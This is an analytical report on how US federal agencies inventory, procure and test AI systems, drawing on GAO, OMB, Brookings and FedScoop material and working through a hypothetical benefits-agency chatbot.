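Agencies write their own inventory entries. An entry shows that an official was willing to publish a claim, which auditors and journalists can then check, but it doesn't show that the testing was any good. The benefits agency could enter "testing complete" for its chatbot whether it had tested it with 500 questions or 20. A blank field is also ambiguous, because the agency may have done the test and not reported it.

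An auditor could learn much more by asking for the evidence behind a random sample of entries. If 12 of the 90 Veterans Affairs entries had no adequate test report, a sample of 20 would miss all 12 only about 4 per cent of the time. If the auditor found good reports for all 20, the department's claim would be fairly credible, even though the auditor had checked less than a quarter of the systems.

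Such a sample would still miss systems that an agency had left out of its inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to list every high-impact use individually, but this depends on someone recognising the use as high-impact. The Small Business Administration (SBA) listed no high-impact uses in April. In September, FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) described a report by the SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, on a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, while managers said it was not, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent.

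The SBA had also not convened its AI governance board or finished its AI strategy. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. The case is small, but it shows how an agency can appear to have no high-risk systems because it has no working process for identifying them.

How agencies classify their AI uses is a wider problem. Brookings identified just over 1,000 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-risk label and 32 lost it. For more than half of the 32, the agency removed the label because it said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

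Agencies decided that a further 110 uses were not high-impact, even though they were of kinds that agencies must presume to be high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested asking a simpler question: whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That would bring in tools that summarise and recommend, but also many harmless ones, so an agency that adopted it would need lighter requirements for the least risky tools.

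Some reclassifications are probably right. Energy's two Copilot tools, for example, are general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and most uses of them are unlikely to decide anyone's rights. But the label should depend on what staff use the tools for, and an inventory entry rarely gives enough detail to judge that. Energy also reported the only waiver that FedScoop described, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos. It waived an independent review that the rules did not seem to require, because the department had classed the tool as not high-impact.

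The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories for the 2022 fiscal year. Reporting does not always improve over time. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs published less about its safeguards in 2025 than in 2024, which gave her less confidence in those safeguards.

An agency could make its entries much more useful by adding a two-line summary of each test report.

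### Testing a system that somebody else built

According to Brookings, contractors were involved in developing 72 per cent of the deployed AI uses for which agencies told OMB who the developer was. The success of most testing strategies will therefore depend on how well they work for systems that agencies buy.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. GAO read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at these agencies and at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. The sample was not representative, and GAO did not test the systems itself. But officials at all five agencies said they did not know how best to test AI before and after a purchase and could not get enough help from people who did.

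The shortage of experts causes problems before any testing starts. When Veterans Affairs was buying a system to help assess benefit claims, officials struggled to write criteria for choosing between suppliers because they lacked technical expertise. The benefits agency could easily have the same trouble. Without a data scientist, its buyers might give full marks to a supplier that promised "95 per cent accuracy" and not ask which questions were used to measure it. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed work on a purchase.

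Buying an AI tool quickly can also leave an agency unable to require testing. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted a generative AI tool to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so they met their deadline by using an existing one. Its terms did not let them require the supplier to carry out post-award tests that would have improved the tool.

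In another FEMA project, a model assessed damage to buildings from aerial photographs. Staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record. Other FEMA staff using the same contract could have relied on the model without knowing about either weakness. Homeland Security told GAO in February 2026 that it had retired both FEMA systems.

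The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify its cost. That was a good use of evidence, but officials did not write down what they had learned, which could have helped the department's several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

GAO recommended that the four agencies require staff to collect such lessons and send them to a shared library run by GSA. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. The library will help only if staff record failures as frankly as successes, which may be difficult when the supplier is still under contract.

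GAO's study describes Maven, a military system that finds possible targets in satellite and aerial images. Its early contracts had no clear requirements for the AI, so officials couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. Officials later added performance measures and used small contracts to try several companies' systems before committing to larger ones. The benefits agency could similarly pay three suppliers 20,000 each for a four-week trial on questions they had not seen. If the full contract were worth 2 million, the trials would add 3 per cent to the cost and might prevent a very expensive mistake.

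### What the contract has to allow

The US government's main rules for buying AI are in OMB director Russell Vought's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. They exclude national security systems and common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

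GAO's summary lists testing before the award among the steps that OMB encourages. The memorandum's own wording is stronger, because agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". It then sets out terms that the benefits agency could apply as follows:

| Subject | What M-25-22 requires or encourages | Possible term for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Suppliers must give agencies the access and time to complete an independent evaluation | A test connection with the same model and settings as the live service |
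| Test data | Agencies must use data they have defined, which suppliers should not be able to see | The supplier may not keep the test questions or train on them |
| Tests by the supplier | Agencies may allow these, but must watch them closely and obtain results detailed enough to reproduce, if practicable | The supplier provides every question, answer and marking rule, not only the score |
| Openness | Contracts must describe the supplier's test procedures and must not stop agencies sharing them and the results internally | Testers, the independent reviewer and the governance board may read everything |
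| Monitoring | Agencies must be able to evaluate the system regularly, for example quarterly | The price includes enough requests for quarterly tests |
| New versions | OMB encourages terms that make suppliers meet a standard before release, or return to the old version | The old model stays in service until the new one passes |

The rules on access and test data are strong. The last row is the weakest, because OMB only encourages contract terms on new versions, and a rented model can change many times during a contract. Suppose the chatbot's full test plan takes 15 working days and the supplier gives five working days' notice of a new model. The chatbot will then give about 20,000 answers over two weeks using a model that the agency has not finished testing. The agency should ask for notice at least as long as its tests take.

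The rule on openness protects sharing only within an agency, but the benefits agency might also want to warn another department about a fault in the same product. The agency would be sensible to secure that right in the contract while the supplier still wants the sale.

Another difficulty is that two memoranda word the definition of high-impact AI differently. Under M-25-21, the AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision, but Vought paraphrases this in the buying memorandum as "the primary basis". The second wording is narrower, because a decision can have several principal bases but only one primary basis. A buyer who read only the buying memorandum might leave out the contract terms that a high-impact system needs. Agencies should use the broader wording, because the buying memorandum refers back to M-25-21 for the definition.

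OMB's later memorandum, M-26-04, covers language models and what suppliers must disclose. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. When they invite bids, they must ask for at least four things: the supplier's policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency that needs more can ask for the system's standing instructions, benchmark scores, the results and methods of bias tests, and details of red teaming.

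OMB wrote the memorandum to make sure that models are truthful and politically neutral, so the red teaming in it concerns biased outputs. A supplier could make these disclosures in full without covering data leaks or hidden instructions in web pages. But OMB lets agencies use the disclosures more widely when comparing bids if they state this in the solicitation. The benefits agency should state this in its solicitation and ask separately about security.

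OMB also advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), where they can avoid it. This limits white-box testing, but the compromise is reasonable for a chatbot. Few benefits agencies have staff who could examine the weights, and knowing exactly which version of the model is running would help them more.

Putting such rules into practice takes time. The Energy Department's policy for carrying out M-26-04, *Unbiased AI Principles*, is dated May 2026, about two months after OMB's deadline. It covers documents, internal controls and contractual safeguards.

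Officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that their standard contract language for AI was out of date and that government-wide wording would help. GSA has since issued an AI clause before formal rulemaking. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the clause was due to take effect on 19 October 2026 and included changes that industry groups had requested. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections during drafting, including to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. It is too early to know whether the clause makes testing easier. Agencies that use it should compare it with the terms above and add whatever is missing.

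### Sharing the work through USAi

Many agencies buy the same few language models, so they waste work if each starts testing from scratch. If 30 agencies each spend 15 days testing the same model, they use 450 days of work. If a central team spends 40 days testing it and each agency adds four days of tests for its own use, the total is 160 days.

This is part of the reasoning behind USAi, GSA's shared platform. At the platform's launch, GSA promised an evaluation suite and a place where staff could try models before their agencies decided what to buy. In March 2026, GSA and NIST's AI centre agreed to improve this testing. The centre was to supply tools, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and assist with trials in real government work. GSA said the two would also write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*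 (2026) also lists tools for measuring performance after deployment.

GSA has done some of this work itself. Its officials told GAO that they were running a set of performance tests on leading models and tracking the results over time, partly to find out whether new versions justified their often much higher prices. They planned to complete reliability tests before awarding multi-year contracts. They had also chosen to pay by usage because they did not expect most employees to use the platform much.

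The partnership's guidelines, checklists and tools are harder to find. Neither announcement gave a delivery date for them, and there is little public evidence that agencies are using them. NIST's centre has produced results with other partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October on DualChem, a benchmark from the company Scale meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. DualChem will be useful to some agencies, but not to one that answers questions about housing support.

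GSA also began charging agencies for USAi in September 2026, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), an official said GSA aims to handle all acquisition and testing issues for the agencies that pay. The benefits agency should ask to see the test results before relying on this. It would be reasonable to pay for detailed, recent evidence about the models, but a general assurance that GSA has tested them would be little use to the chatbot's reviewer.

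Even excellent central testing would cover only the models, so the benefits agency would still need its own testers for the rest of the chatbot.

### Too few people to do the testing

The clearest figures on staff losses come from the Pentagon office that oversees operational and live-fire testing. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or that the law did not require, and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the numbers before and after:

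| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes on the office's oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

The office went from about three programmes per authorised post to nearly four. The ratio is rough, because the figures come from different dates, contractors do some of the analysis, and some authorised posts may be empty. It also understates the change, because the office now oversees a third fewer programmes. The staff cuts were only one of several reasons for the shorter list. The figures cover weapons in general, not only those with AI.

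The partial recovery was uneven. Posts in the cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five and then rose to nine, while those in the area covering land warfare fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five. GAO suggested that Congress may need to consider whether to require oversight of programmes outside the largest category, such as classified ones and those on a faster purchasing route.

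Civilian agencies, by contrast, never had many AI specialists. Brookings counted more than 56,000 federal job advertisements for technical posts since 2016, and only about 1,600 mentioned AI skills. The annual number mentioning AI skills reached 318 in 2024. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time posts that explicitly required AI expertise. Advertisements are an imperfect measure, because an experienced software tester can learn to test AI without changing jobs. But new recruits were easier to dismiss during the 2025 cuts, and nobody knows how many recently hired specialists left.

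Some officials have concluded that people can no longer check what AI does. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the Agriculture Department, said in October that the department no longer had the staff or contract support for this. Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, not about testing. He said AI agents should have minimal privileges and should run without a person only where an agency has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, wanted to keep people involved.

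Rojas's argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Suppose the benefits agency's AI agent updates 2,000 claimants' records a week. At three minutes each, checking every update would take 100 hours, or nearly three full-time jobs. The agency could check a random 200 in ten hours. If 2 per cent of the updates are wrong, the sample will contain about four of the 40 errors, which is enough to estimate the error rate roughly but leaves about 36 errors in claimants' records.

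Sampling can therefore replace full human review as a source of evidence, but not as a safeguard. The agency could keep human approval for the updates that would do the most harm if wrong. If 100 updates a week change a claimant's bank account, checking them would take five hours. The agency would then need stronger tests for the remaining 1,900, because no person would catch the agent's mistakes before they affected claimants.

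Staff shortages also limit how many projects an agency can support. The Library of Congress runs an AI sandbox for its employees, and its director of digital strategy said it often receives more proposals than it can support because each project gets a lot of help. Limiting the number of projects is less popular than approving them all, but it protects the quality of the support and would also suit a small test team.

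### Does testing slow useful adoption?

Many officials think government is too cautious about AI. Technologists told Brookings that agencies have a risk-averse culture and that successful projects often needed a supervisor who gave them explicit permission to experiment. Among the AI uses for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60 per cent were still pilots or in development. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained that slow acquisition and security processes often leave agencies with outdated technology.

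Thorough testing can delay a useful service, and its results may be out of date by the time it ends. If a full round takes three months and the supplier replaces its model every three months, the agency will always be approving a model that is about to be replaced. Brookings similarly argues that pilots may be obsolete before they reach full scale.

However, most of the delay that officials described to GAO had causes other than testing. Senior leaders at Veterans Affairs said that a conventional contract can take two years to award because of market research requirements and an approval process that can last a year. Suppose the chatbot takes 60 weeks from proposal to launch, with 50 weeks for contracts and security approval, six for testing and four for training staff. Halving the testing time would bring the launch forward by three weeks, or 5 per cent, while cutting the time for contracts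 and security approval by a fifth would bring it forward by ten weeks.

The growth in reported AI uses also casts doubt on the claim that safeguards have blocked adoption. Agencies reported 69 per cent more uses in 2025 than in 2024, while OMB's testing requirements were in place. Part of that increase came from fuller reporting, since NASA alone went from 18 uses to 425 after it began to include research projects. The figures can't show how many more systems agencies would have launched with fewer rules.

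GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which is not specific to AI, notes that weapons programmes often blame late deliveries on problems found during testing. According to GAO, testing reveals that earlier plans were too optimistic. The average time to deliver a first working capability was about 12 years for 79 major programmes in 2025, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in 2019.

GAO recommends starting testing sooner. Its 13 recommendations would have the Department of Defense and the military services involve testers when they first plan a purchase, test in repeated cycles, use digital replicas of the equipment, and get user feedback throughout. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. GAO based these practices on how leading companies develop products, so they are plausible for AI, but GAO's findings do not show that they would save a benefits agency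 time.

The logic carries over fairly easily. If a tester reads the chatbot's requirements in the first month and notices that the rule pages barely cover carers, writers can add the missing pages while the developers carry on with other work. If testers discover the gap two weeks before the launch, the service has to wait until the writers have added the same pages.

In November 2025, the Secretary of Defense took a partly different approach, ordering the department to modernise its test facilities, make testing more adaptable and reduce test oversight. The first two changes could speed up testing without weakening it. Reducing oversight is riskier because it saves time on faulty systems as well as sound ones, and officials may not discover the faults until a system is in use.
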